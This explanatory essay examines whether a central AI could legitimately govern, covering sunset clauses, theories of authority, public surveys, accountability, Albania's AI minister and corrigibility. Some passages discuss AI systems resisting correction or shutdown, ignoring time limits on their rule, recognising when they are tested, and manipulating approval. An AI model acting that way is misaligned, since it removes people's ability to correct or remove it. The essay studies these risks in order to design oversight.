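A sunset clause makes a law or institution expire on a certain date unless people renew it. This puts the burden of winning a vote on the institution's supporters, rather than on its opponents as an ordinary amendment rule does. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years because he believed one generation had no right to bind the next. The American constitution has no such clause and has been in force since 1789.

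In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends explicit time limits for major new laws and institutions, with 20 years as an example. He also suggests that a limit could be set as an amount of computing instead of a number of years. This could matter for a government of fast machines, because an AI that thought 100 times faster than a person would do 2,000 years' worth of thinking in 20 years. The world might change a great deal before the first vote on renewal.

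MacAskill's historical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. He says the time limit helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. A time limit could help in the same way with a central AI, since a government that would never accept one permanently might accept it for 20 years.

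Renewal votes can end good rules as well as bad ones. If polities vote every 20 years, a bad government with a 40% chance of losing each vote has only about an 8% chance of surviving all five votes in a century. But if a ban on a deadly weapon has a 95% chance of renewal each time, it still has a 23% chance of lapsing within the century. A strong country could also threaten to vote against renewal unless the others paid it. The polities could let ordinary powers expire while the weapons ban continues until they agree on a replacement. But the central AI would then keep the power to enforce the ban, which is most of what makes it a singleton.

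Voters also need a real alternative to the AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that once human institutions lose enough of their expertise, they have little reason to pay for rebuilding it, because that spending would compete with AI systems that already work. A country whose finance ministry could no longer draw up a budget would vote for renewal every time, however badly the AI governed. For the vote to matter, polities would have to keep trained officials, their own records and working alternatives throughout, even though these would look like a waste of money in years when the AI governed well.

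Formation Research suggests that designers could give an AI a limited lifespan or make its performance decline until it stopped working. Such a limit would not depend on voters, but designers would have to keep the AI from becoming dangerously unreliable while it was still in charge of water and hospitals. The group also warns that the idea fails if the AI can modify its own design, which makes it a weak safeguard against a superintelligence.

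An AI that held the highest authority could ignore a time limit on its rule unless it was corrigible, meaning disposed to accept replacement and shutdown. A time limit is more reliable during a trial period, when countries still have their own armies and officials and can take back their powers themselves. Intelsat's members were in this position when their interim agreements ended. Countries that had already given up their armies would be relying on the central AI to step down as promised.

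## Whether an AI could have the right to rule

A central AI could have both the power and the competence to rule and still lack legitimacy, which is the right to rule. An invading army has power over a city without any right to govern it, and a brilliant engineer may know how to run the waterworks without having the right to take them over. Similarly, even if the central AI shared rivers fairly, its sub-agents followed their instructions, and it corrected its mistakes quickly, people could still ask why they should obey it.

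### The argument from good results

The simplest argument for AI rule has two premises:

1. The right to rule belongs to whoever would govern with the most just and beneficial results.
2. The central AI would get better results than any human government.

The central AI therefore has the right to rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose dirty water kills 50 people a year in a city with an elected council, and a sub-agent would prevent 45 of those deaths. The families of the 45 might not care that the council won an election. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government and warns against dismissing it.

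People disagree about what counts as a better result. Nearly everyone wants clean water, but one country might give up some growth to keep its forests while another would cut them down. A government that weighs forests against growth has already chosen between values, so it can't prove its right to rule by pointing to the result. The central AI could let each country choose its own balance, as in the federal version, but then its claim to rule would rest on respecting people's choices as well as on results.

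### Raz's service conception

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority exists to serve the people under it. Applied to the central AI, his argument has three premises:

1. People already have reasons to act in certain ways, such as leaving enough water for others.
2. An authority has a claim to someone's obedience if she would act on those reasons better by following it than by relying on her own judgement.
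3. People would act on their reasons better by following the central AI.

The AI would then have authority over the people it governs even if they couldn't reconstruct its reasoning. Suppose a farmer has to decide each week whether pumping from the river will harm people downstream. Out of 100 weeks, she would judge correctly in 70 and the sub-agent would judge correctly in 95. If she overrules it in the ten weeks when she feels surest, but is right in only three of them, she ends up correct in 91 weeks instead of 95. She does best if she treats its orders as binding and doesn't weigh them against her own opinion.

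On Raz's view, an authority has power only over the people and matters where it helps. He also held that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Most people would want to choose their own spouse even if an AI could choose better. If governing one's own town is such a matter, the AI's better judgement doesn't entitle it to take over.

A defender of the AI could reply that a city is unlike a marriage. A resident who loses a vote in a city of 800,000 has to live with other people's decision, so she doesn't decide for herself under a council either. This reply is good if self-government is valuable because it lets people get their own way, but weaker if it is valuable because it lets them take part on equal terms.

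### Experts, bosses and public reasons

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund criticised the step from knowing best to having the right to give orders, which he called the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian in a restaurant may know what another diner should eat, but she has no right to take away his plate. Estlund argues that nobody has authority over other people unless they could all accept the grounds for it, leaving aside unreasonable objections, and that reasonable people can object to any particular expert's claim to rule them. He concludes that expertise alone doesn't make anyone a legitimate ruler.

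Rost finds the same distinction in a 2016 ruling by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, to inform a sentence but not to determine it. The judges also had to receive warnings about the program's limitations.

The best reply comes from one of Estlund's own examples, in which a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash. She seems to have authority over him even if he refuses to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. A central AI might claim the same authority if it alone could stop a deadly virus. But that authority would cover ordering a quarantine, not setting school timetables, and it would end with the emergency.

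In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, and that its defenders must give reasons those citizens can accept. If the central AI's real reasons are beyond human understanding, citizens can't tell whether they are acceptable, so on this view its rule would be illegitimate even if the reasons were excellent.

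But Rawls's requirement applies to the constitution and basic questions of justice, not to every official decision. Most people can't follow the engineering behind a dam, but they can understand why a constitution lets engineers design dams. They might likewise understand why an AI should manage rivers. This reply is weaker for the unitary version, in which the AI would also decide who may speak, worship or own land.

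The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that legitimate law has to arise from discussion among free and equal citizens. An AI that wrote every law alone would not meet this requirement, even if it explained the laws clearly enough to meet Rawls's demand for accessible reasons.

### Visible equality and rule by guardians

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano defended democracy on the ground that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. His argument, applied to AI, has these premises:

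1. People have equal moral standing, but their interests conflict.
2. Everyone's judgement about a fair compromise is fallible and biased towards what they already know, so a ruler's assurance of fairness isn't enough.
3. An equal vote is a public sign of equal standing, and the central AI gives people no such vote over its decisions.

The AI would therefore wrong people even if it counted everyone's interests equally, because they couldn't see that it did. One reply is that the AI would make people more visibly equal than elections do, since no billionaire could buy influence over it and everyone would be equally powerless. But the AI's values have to come from somewhere. If its developers chose them, the developers' judgement would count for more than anybody else's, and the people who had no say might notice this every time the AI decided a moral question.

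In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined Plato's idea of guardians, rulers who govern because they know best. Dahl argued that guardians would need moral understanding, good intentions and technical skill, and that no group of people has enough of all three to deserve unchecked power.

This argument would fail against an AI that governs well, since the AI would have the qualities that human guardians lack. But Dahl had another reason for valuing democracy, which is that people develop by governing themselves and take responsibility for the rules they live under. Even a perfect guardian would take that away. The residents of a well-run town might never have to persuade a neighbour, accept a defeat or live with a bad decision they had made themselves. How much this matters compared with 45 lives a year is a question of values that better evidence about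 the AI wouldn't settle.

### The benevolent master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defined freedom as non-domination. A person is free in this sense if nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in her choices, even if nobody uses it. His argument is the most direct challenge to an AI that governs well:

1. Anyone who lives under another agent's uncontrolled power is unfree.
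2. The central AI has such power over everyone.
3. Kindness affects how the AI uses its power but doesn't put that power under anyone's control.

People would therefore be unfree even under the kindest possible AI. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that a master can control a slave without doing anything, because the slave expects him to step in if displeased and adjusts his behaviour in advance. A national parliament might likewise drop a bill on private laboratories because it expected the central AI to classify it as a security matter, and there would be no record of the AI overruling a parliament.

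In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's argument to superintelligence. He compares humanity's position with that of pets, which remain pets even when their owners are kind.

Critics can reply that this argument implies an all-powerful God would make people slaves, because God would also have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere. Many believers reject that conclusion, perhaps because they think a perfectly good being couldn't act arbitrarily. By that reasoning, an AI that was certain never to act against people's interests might not dominate them either. Pettit's followers could answer that a free person shouldn't have to depend on someone else's goodness, however reliable.

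Republicans must also take seriously a reply based on their own concern about domination. People can dominate one another in private, as when an employer keeps workers in debt so that they can't leave. A central AI could free those workers from their employers. They would still have a master, but a distant one that didn't exploit them. Many would gladly accept that exchange, although they would have no remedy if the AI changed.

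Pettit holds that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share control over it equally. The central AI fails this test even in the minimal version, where a country sets its own taxes only as long as the AI chooses not to interfere.

### Rost's six conditions

In a preprint from 2026, Rost combined many of these objections into one test. It is one author's conceptual work, with no experiments, and Rost runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. The test has six dimensions:

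- legitimacy, or whether the arrangement meets a defensible standard for the right to rule
- accountability, or whether it must justify its actions and face sanctions
- corrigibility, or whether people can correct it or shut it down
- non-domination, or whether people can effectively contest what it does
- subsidiarity, or whether it acts only where lower levels can't
- institutional resilience, or whether its failures stay limited and the rest of government can carry on without it.

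Rost treats each one as necessary, so a proposal that fails even one is inadequate. Existing institutions don't fully meet this demanding standard either.

Rost applied the test to a bounded AI, which human institutions can dissolve and whose narrow mandate they must periodically renew. Rost assumed that the AI at least tries to do its job. The AI still failed on four dimensions because of the gap in ability between it and the people it governs. Rost thinks better institutions might repair the failures of subsidiarity and resilience, while fixing accountability and corrigibility depends partly on technical progress. Legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds.

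The finding on legitimacy depends on a distinction between hidden reasoning and reasoning that nobody could follow. COMPAS was hidden because its developer claimed a trade secret, but people could have understood the program if they had seen it. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a patient reader can work through it. A superintelligent AI might publish every step of its reasoning and still leave people unable to follow it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems could reveal hidden reasoning, but they couldn't help people follow reasoning that is beyond human understanding.

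Rost expects that people normally won't be able to follow an AI's reasoning, because an AI that reasoned only in ways people understand would lose its advantage over them. But people can sometimes check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. An AI might search billions of possible school timetables in a way no person could follow, yet any teacher could check that the result never puts her in two rooms at once. Decisions that rest on forecasts, such as whether to ban a line of research, are harder to check, because people would need to know what would have happened without the ban. Rost accepts that if hidden reasoning turns out to be the only problem, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical one.

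Rost considers Raz's argument, which doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, the most promising route to legitimacy, but only where people can judge the authority's record for themselves. A very capable AI would change so much that it would be hard to compare life with and without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to judge it. People would also need to know whether those statistics measured what they cared about, and the AI might understand this better than they did. They could still easily judge some results, such as whether their city is at war or their tap water makes them ill.

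On non-domination, Rost argues that the usual remedies do not work against a superintelligent AI. People dominated by a human agency can replace its officials or narrow its powers. But if the domination comes from the gap in ability between people and a superintelligent AI, replacing that AI with another leaves the gap as wide as before.

An obvious objection is that Rost's standards settle the verdict in advance. They come from democratic and republican theories that require rulers to give understandable reasons and submit to challenge, and an AI that Rost defines as far beyond human understanding could hardly pass. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test: COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy, while central banks largely pass on accountability. This shows that not everything fails the test, but it might still be biased against AI. Rost's other reply is more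 convincing. The test makes the theories' assumptions explicit, so readers can ask whether each failure is a fault in the AI's rule or a limit of the theory. Someone who believes that only results matter can accept the whole analysis and still favour the AI.

### What consent would require

If the polities freely agreed to the central AI's rule, many of these objections would be weaker. But someone has to decide whose agreement counts. Suppose the AI needs the consent of 67 of the 100 national polities, all of equal size. If 51% of voters say yes in 67 of them and everyone in the other 33 says no, the AI takes power with the support of only 34% of the world's voters. A single world vote could instead impose the AI on polities that unanimously reject it. If 80% of voters say yes in 67 polities and nobody does in the other 33, the AI wins with 54% of the vote.

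Consent from every person would avoid both problems, but it is practically impossible. Even if 99.9% of 8 billion people agreed, 8 million would not. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people give tacit consent to a government by living in its territory and using its roads. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who can't afford to leave has no real choice. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. Under a world government, even a rich person would have nowhere to go.

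Consent given in a single vote also weakens as new voters replace old ones. If voters' ages are spread evenly between 18 and 78, then 30 years after the vote half of the electorate has never voted on the AI, and after 60 years nobody in it has. Repeated votes would give later generations a say, as long as they still had a workable alternative and the AI accepted the result.

The form of consent may need to differ between polities. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that legitimacy is local, and that rules for AI should come from bodies a polity already recognises, be justified in a familiar form and be open to challenge. One country might require a referendum and another a vote in parliament. People in both countries might not accept a uniform online ballot that the central AI designed and counted.

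A polity that refuses presents the hardest case. The central AI could respond in three ways:

- It could leave the polity alone. If the polity could then build a weapon that threatened the AI's supremacy, the world would not have a singleton, and the other polities would lose the protection they had agreed to.
- It could put pressure on the polity, for example by cutting off trade. Refusing to share the benefits of membership may be fair, but a country that joins because its people would otherwise starve hasn't freely consented.
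- It could use force. The AI would then rule that polity without its consent, whatever the other 99 had agreed.

Kant opposed using force in this way. In *Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that individuals living without law may have a duty to enter a state, but that nobody may force an existing state into a larger one, because it already has a lawful constitution of its own. Self-defence could justify an exception, since countries may stop a neighbour from building a weapon that could destroy them, even if the neighbour never agreed to a ban. But that right only covers preventing the weapon and doesn't extend to running the neighbour's courts. Overriding a polity's refusal is therefore easiest to justify in the minimal version and hardest in the unitary one.

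Some theories don't require consent. The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent compares a state to a trustee, whose authority comes from a duty to act in someone else's interest. Guardians, for example, may have authority over children who didn't choose them. Rost considers this the kind of theory most open to AI government, but it requires that people can judge the trustee's work and end the arrangement. A bounded AI might meet these conditions, but a central AI that nobody can remove would not.

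### What surveys have found

Pollsters have asked people whether they want AI to govern. In *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), Pew Research Center asked 2,505 American adults how large a role AI should play in several activities, including governing the country. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely American voters under 40 for its *Toplines* (2025). The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues.

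| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | What role should AI play in "making decisions about how to govern the country"? | 4% big, 23% small, 60% none, 13% not sure |
| Rasmussen Reports | Would you take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control most policy decisions? | 41% support, 49% oppose |
| Rasmussen Reports | Would you let an advanced AI determine the rights of individuals and families? | 36% support, 56% oppose |
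| Rasmussen Reports | Would you let an advanced AI control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war? | 35% support, 56% oppose |
| Collective Intelligence Project | How would you most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, 8.4% a human deciding for them, 49.7% an AI that helps them understand while they decide |
| Collective Intelligence Project | If AI decided more accurately than humans, should it ever decide the rules everyone lives under? | 65.8% said never |

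The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. In its question on policy, Rasmussen told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and asked them to imagine that AI continues to improve. Pew's question had no such introduction. Rasmussen's survey, which the Heartland Institute sponsored, also covered only younger voters (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*). The Global Dialogues don't represent any country's population, since participants needed reliable internet access and 67% were under 35.

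The last question in the table comes closest to the assumption that the AI governs well. About two-thirds still rejected AI rule when they had to suppose that the AI was more accurate. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one explanation, that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. Pew's respondents were similarly more opposed to AI in personal matters. Two-thirds wanted AI to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, but only 12% wanted it to have no role in forecasting the weather.

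In the same round of the Global Dialogues, however, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, ten times as many as wanted an AI to decide for them. Respondents seem to be making Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss. Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) gives 58% for the belief that AI could decide better, but that is probably a mix-up. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) reports that 58% trust chatbots more than their representatives and 37% think AI could decide better.

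People are more open to AI that shares power with humans than to AI that decides alone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites research in which over 60% approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. It also notes that support in theory may not become support in practice, since a candidate called AI Mayor received only 516 votes in a 2022 election. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2020 German experiment in which participants consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported a human decision-maker.

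Good performance might not remove this reluctance. In the survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read about AI doing useful routine work trusted the government more but felt they had less control. People might likewise grow to trust a successful central AI more while feeling less and less in charge of their own government.

### Why approval is not enough

These surveys measure whether people believe an AI should rule, not whether it would have the right to. Suppose a stranger secretly takes over a woman's bank account, invests her savings well and then tells her what he has done. She may be delighted with the result, but he had no right to do it. If she now asks him to continue, her permission gives him a right that his success did not, but only over her own account and not her sister's.

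Majority approval of the central AI has the same limit. Even if 90% of people are happy with it, that doesn't show that the other 10% have agreed to anything. Elections also bind people who voted for the losing side, but those people had an equal vote and can try to win next time. People who object to the central AI would have no equal vote and no later chance to win.

Approval can also depend on how a ruler presents its decisions. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) studied "losers' consent", which means accepting an outcome as fair even when it isn't the one you wanted. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences with policy questions, and a display showed these experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, using the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions that went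 against their stated preferences. Understanding one's neighbours is a good reason to accept a defeat, but a central AI could use the same method to raise its approval without changing any decisions.

Approval also has a practical use for a human government. Trivedi and colleagues argue that institutions can coordinate people only while those people accept them as legitimate, because people who don't will resist, evade the rules or withdraw. A ruler who loses public support may lose tax revenue and soldiers, but a central AI that had replaced human soldiers and police could keep governing without that support. Public approval would be better evidence of the AI's right to rule if people could remove the AI by withdrawing their approval.

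## Holding the system to account and overriding it

Someone who dislikes one decision usually wants that decision changed, not the whole government removed. Getting it changed depends on accountability. Accountable officials are open to inspection, must justify their decisions and face sanctions if they can't. Where accountability fails, people need a way to override the system or shut it down.

### One refused permit

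In the federal version of the 10,101-agent government, the owner of a plant nursery asks her city for a permit to drill a well. The local sub-agent refuses because the central AI, which governs shared rivers, bans new wells within 500 metres of the river, and the sub-agent's map shows hers at 480 metres. If the refusal is a mistake, the remedy depends on where the mistake happened.

| Mistake | Who can explain it | Who can reverse it | Who bears responsibility |
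|---|---|---|---|
| The well is really 530 metres away | The local sub-agent | The city's permit agency or a court | The city |
| The national sub-agent left out an exemption for wells that replace old ones | The national sub-agent | A court that has the original rule | The central AI, on whose behalf the sub-agent acted |
| Solid rock separates the well from the river, so the ban serves no purpose there | The central AI | Only the central AI | The central AI, but nobody can punish it |

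Anyone with a good map can correct the distance. The owner can find the missing exemption only by checking the central AI's original text, which her city may never have received. If the rule itself is bad, the local sub-agent will truthfully answer that it applied the rule, and the permit agency will confirm this. Her dispute is then with the central AI, which has no duty to answer her.

The appeals process may also be weaker than it looks. Suppose the owner can appeal to the permit agency, then to a water regulator and finally to a court. If each of them independently corrects 70% of the wrongful refusals that reach it, 27 out of 1,000 remain after all three appeals. But if all three follow the advice of one model, which misses the same cases every time, 300 remain. The number could be even higher, because copies of the same model issued the refusals and are likely to repeat the mistake.

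A low number of successful appeals could mean that the sub-agents rarely make mistakes, or that the appeal bodies make the same mistakes, and nobody could tell which from the count alone. Giving the court a model from another company would help only somewhat, since leading models from competing companies share many errors. A geologist who pumped water from a test hole and watched the river would be a better check, because her result wouldn't depend on a model's opinion.

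Even a successful appeal might not make anyone responsible. A court could order the city to pay for the plants the nursery lost, but the money would come from residents who had no say in the rule, and the central AI would lose nothing.

### The three parts of accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens divided accountability into three parts. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes them as follows:

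- Information: outsiders can observe what the agent did.
- Debate: a competent body can require the agent to justify its conduct.
- Judgment: that body can impose consequences if the conduct was unsatisfactory.

For the nursery owner, information means the map and the text of the rule. Debate means a hearing where someone has to explain why the rule should apply to a well behind solid rock. Judgment means the hearing can end with a permit, compensation or a new rule. A government could give her the map and the hearing but ignore the outcome.

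Central banks have all three parts, even though their staff know far more about money than most politicians do. As Rost explains, the banks publish the minutes of their meetings, their leaders testify before legislatures, and politicians choose who fills the top posts. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can check whether inflation is on target and whether the bank's reasons make sense.

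Because these parts work separately, one can make up for a weakness in another. A central bank that explains its decisions badly may still have to face a hostile committee, and its governor may still lose the job.

### Why the parts could fail together

Rost argues that this mutual protection would disappear if the overseers could no longer judge the agent, because all three parts depend on that ability. Published records are of little use to readers who can't follow them. A hearing achieves little if the committee can't tell a good justification from a bad one. And the committee can't know when to punish the AI without knowing whether it performed badly.

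The AI might also find a way around punishment, and an agent that isn't a person can't really be dismissed. A city could demand a new sub-agent, but a fresh copy of the same model would probably make the same decisions.

Residents would still know when their taps were dry, but as Rost points out, people can see an outcome without being able to tell what caused it. If the AI blamed a drought, residents would need their own hydrologists to find out whether a better plan would have saved enough water. The overseers therefore need independent ways to check the AI's most important claims, though they don't have to match its intelligence.

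No central AI runs a government on which to test this, so Rost rated six existing arrangements instead. Five oversee AI, and the sixth inspects nuclear sites and is often proposed as a model for AI. In the table, "correction" means the power to correct or stop the system that the arrangement oversees.

| Arrangement | Accountability | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in American courts | Strained | Adequate |
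| Approval of medical AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Strong | Strong |
| The European Union's AI Act | Strained | Adequate |
| Nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Strong | Strained |
| Testing of new models by the UK's AI Security Institute | Adequate | Failing |
| AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | Failing | Strained |

The ratings don't consistently get worse as AI becomes more capable. Sentencing software is the simplest AI in the table, yet its accountability is strained. The voluntary commitments cover the most capable models and fail on all three of Bovens's parts, but they would be weak rules for any technology. Rost concedes that six cases can't separate the effects of capable AI from those of weak institutions. The ratings are also one person's judgement.

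Nuclear inspections suggest what overseers of a central AI could still do. Inspectors can count centrifuges and test samples for traces of nuclear material without being cleverer than the engineers who built the site. Tests of an AI's abilities are less conclusive, because they can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested.

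Much of a local sub-agent's work leaves physical results that people could inspect, such as wells, pipes and clean or dirty water. The central AI's reasons for banning a line of research would be much harder to inspect.

### AI in public office today

Public institutions already use AI in decisions that humans still formally make. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin court limited how judges could use the COMPAS program in sentencing. These limits kept human judges responsible for the sentences, but didn't let defendants inspect the program that had helped to decide them.

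Rost found that neither the developer nor the jurisdictions that use such software must justify its errors to any regular body. There is also no systematic way to report errors. Several jurisdictions have nevertheless restricted or withdrawn these programs. They could do so because COMPAS predicted new crimes about as well as untrained volunteers did, so a judge lost little by ignoring it.

A much better program would put more pressure on the judge, who would have to defend every decision to depart from its advice. She might almost always follow the advice, even though it would still not legally bind her.

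In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI called Diella the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence and the task of keeping corruption out of public contracts. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online portal. It has no ministry building, staff or budget, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

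A year later, Diella's role in public contracts was still unclear. El País reports that the head of the procurement agency called the project "still in development", and that officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built and runs Diella over allegedly rigged contracts, and had charged its director. There was no sign that anyone had used Diella to break the law, but the case is a warning that even an incorruptible program would depend on people who may be corrupt.

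Sources differ on who answers for Diella. El País writes that nobody named a person as legally responsible for its decisions. But Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the presidential decrees appointing the government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Both accounts can be true, because Rama may be responsible for the project as a whole while a company that loses a contract still doesn't know whom to sue.

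Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul those parts of the decrees. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court held that Diella has no legal personality and is not a minister, and that a technological tool can't create, expand or transfer public powers. Responsibility always stays with the body or official the law gives the power to. Radio Nacional adds that the court called for human oversight and for a way to suspend the system if someone might have manipulated its data.

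Two judges disagreed with the result. They argued that a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility.

The ruling is clear in principle, but the court never examined the merits of the complaint. It found that the decrees were not the kind of general rule it could review and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. A country can therefore have a strong rule about responsibility even when no one is able to take a violation to court. BiEPAG (2025), a Balkans policy research group, had already warned that Albania has no independent watchdogs to examine how the AI operates.

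In November 2026, Rama announced a second procurement AI called Gjoni. He promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This would give losing bidders information, in Bovens's sense. They would also need an independent body that can hear their complaint and cancel the contract.

Albania's answer would not work under a central AI. The court could return responsibility to a human official because the law had originally given the power to a human. In the unitary version, the sub-agents hold the power themselves, so there is no such official. In the other two versions, a city council could answer for its own school timetable, but no human official could answer for a rule about rivers or weapons that the central AI had reserved for itself.

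### How a limited mandate grows

The minimal and federal versions leave many decisions with people who can be held accountable for them. These limits on the central AI may not last, even if it never openly seizes new power. Rost describes three ways a limited mandate can grow.

Legislatures may hand over powers voluntarily. If the central AI manages rivers well, a parliament has a reason to give it canals, then harbours, then roads. Suppose government has 100 functions, the AI starts with 10, and polities hand over 3% of their remaining functions every year. After 30 years the AI has 64. Every transfer is lawful and the AI never gains more than three functions in a year, so there is never an obvious moment to object.

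This kind of growth isn't necessarily bad. If the AI runs harbours better, the people who voted for the transfer got what they wanted. The danger is that they can't easily reverse it, because the harbour authority dismisses its staff soon after the AI takes over. A constitution could make transfers harder, for example by requiring two votes several years apart, but that would also delay transfers that save lives.

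A crisis can expand the mandate faster. During a drought, the central AI might take control of every city's tap water, even though the federal version leaves tariffs and repairs to cities. If this prevented a disaster, the councils would probably approve it afterwards, setting a precedent for the next drought.

The Roman Republic tried to control this danger by limiting the dictators it appointed in emergencies. They had sweeping powers, but for no more than six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Cincinnatus had lived among the people he ruled and would have faced consequences if he had stayed in power. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies, partly because governments design the rules for granting them better than the rules for ending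 them.

Unclear boundaries are the third way. The nursery's well affects the river, which is a reserved matter, but so do the crops that farmers plant, the roads that carry rain into drains and the number of houses a city allows. A capable AI would notice more of these connections than any human government, and each could justify another central rule. The AI could add these rules in good faith, because the connections would often be real.

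The European Union has a procedure for policing such a boundary. When the European Commission proposes a law, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that countries could deal with the matter themselves. If the objections represent at least a third of the parliaments' votes (a "yellow card"), the Commission must review the proposal, but it may keep it unchanged.

Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to Monti II, a proposed regulation on collective action such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because the Council, where national governments vote, didn't support it. It did not accept that it had been legislating at the wrong level. Rost concludes that the objections succeeded only because the politics already favoured withdrawal. He also cites the legal scholars Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat, who found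 that the parliaments had mostly criticised the proposal's content rather than the level at which it would apply.

A yellow card for the central AI would have the same weakness and a new one. Suppose 34 of the 100 national parliaments have to object, and each has a 40% chance of noticing a particular subtle overreach. If they examine it independently, the chance that at least 34 notice is about 91%. If they all ask copies of one model, they will all notice it or all miss it, and the chance falls to 40%.

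Rost recommends that an independent body settle disputes about boundaries and that governments write emergency rules before a crisis. Both measures could restrain an AI that accepted their authority, but an AI that held the final say would follow them only if it chose to.

### Correction and shutdown

Designers can't assume that an AI will be corrigible, because almost any goal gives it a reason to resist correction and shutdown. For example, a sub-agent whose goal is to maintain the water supply can't do so after someone switches it off, and it may expect its replacement to do worse.

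Rost considers three ways to make a superintelligent AI corrigible and finds a problem with each:

1. The AI could value accepting correction. But giving an AI the right values is the alignment problem, which this approach assumes that developers have already solved.
2. Its design could make it impossible to get around the controls, however clever it is. Researchers are working on this, but nobody has shown that it would work at that level.
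3. The AI could lack the ability to get around the controls. It would then not be the superintelligence that the argument began with.

The last option deserves more attention here because a central AI doesn't have to be superintelligent. An AI of roughly human ability might divide rivers adequately and still be unable to defeat a well-designed control. But if people kept such a control, the AI would no longer be a singleton. They would give up some competence and some protection against rivals in return for the power to correct it.

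A fourth possibility, which Rost suggests, is that a very capable AI might decide for itself to accept correction, because it would govern better if people trusted it. This would be welcome, but people would be relying on the AI to keep reaching the same conclusion, even in a crisis when it believed their correction would be disastrous.

Routine updates raise a smaller version of the problem, and regulators have some experience with it. In what Rost singles out as a notable innovation, the FDA lets the maker of a medical AI device list in advance which changes it may make and which ones need a new review. A city could likewise let its sub-agent receive new map data without a review, but require one for a new way of weighing households against factories. This depends on reviewers who can recognise a significant change. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, but none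 of them was generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

Even a perfectly corrigible AI might be impossible to shut down in practice. Suppose a city has the legal right to dismiss its sub-agent, whose decisions about water cost $5 million a year more than good human management would. If a trained crew is ready to take over, the change costs $4 million, which the city recovers in less than a year. If nobody else can run the pumps, the city faces months of unsafe water and a $60 million cost that would take 12 years to recover, so a sensible council would keep the sub-agent despite its bad decisions.

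The right to shut the system down would still exist, but the threat to use it would no longer influence anyone. This would also weaken ordinary accountability, because the council would have no serious penalty left. A sub-agent could keep its position without resisting or deceiving people, because it could be willing to obey every order, including an order to stop, and still never be told to stop.

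If a city's water tanks hold two days' supply and training an operator takes two years, a council that suddenly discovers dangerous behaviour in the sub-agent running the system can only leave it in charge or turn off the water. An older, simpler control program would give the council a third option, if somebody had maintained and tested it. A copy of the current model would not be much use as a backup, since it might behave in the same dangerous way.

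### The loss of human capacity

Cities could lose the ability to govern without AI through a series of ordinary cost savings. At a waterworks with 60 engineers whose ages are spread evenly over 30-year careers, two retire each year. If it stops hiring when the sub-agent takes over, half the engineers will be left after 15 years and none after 30. Their skills would probably fade sooner, because engineers who only watch a screen get little practice at running a plant in an emergency.

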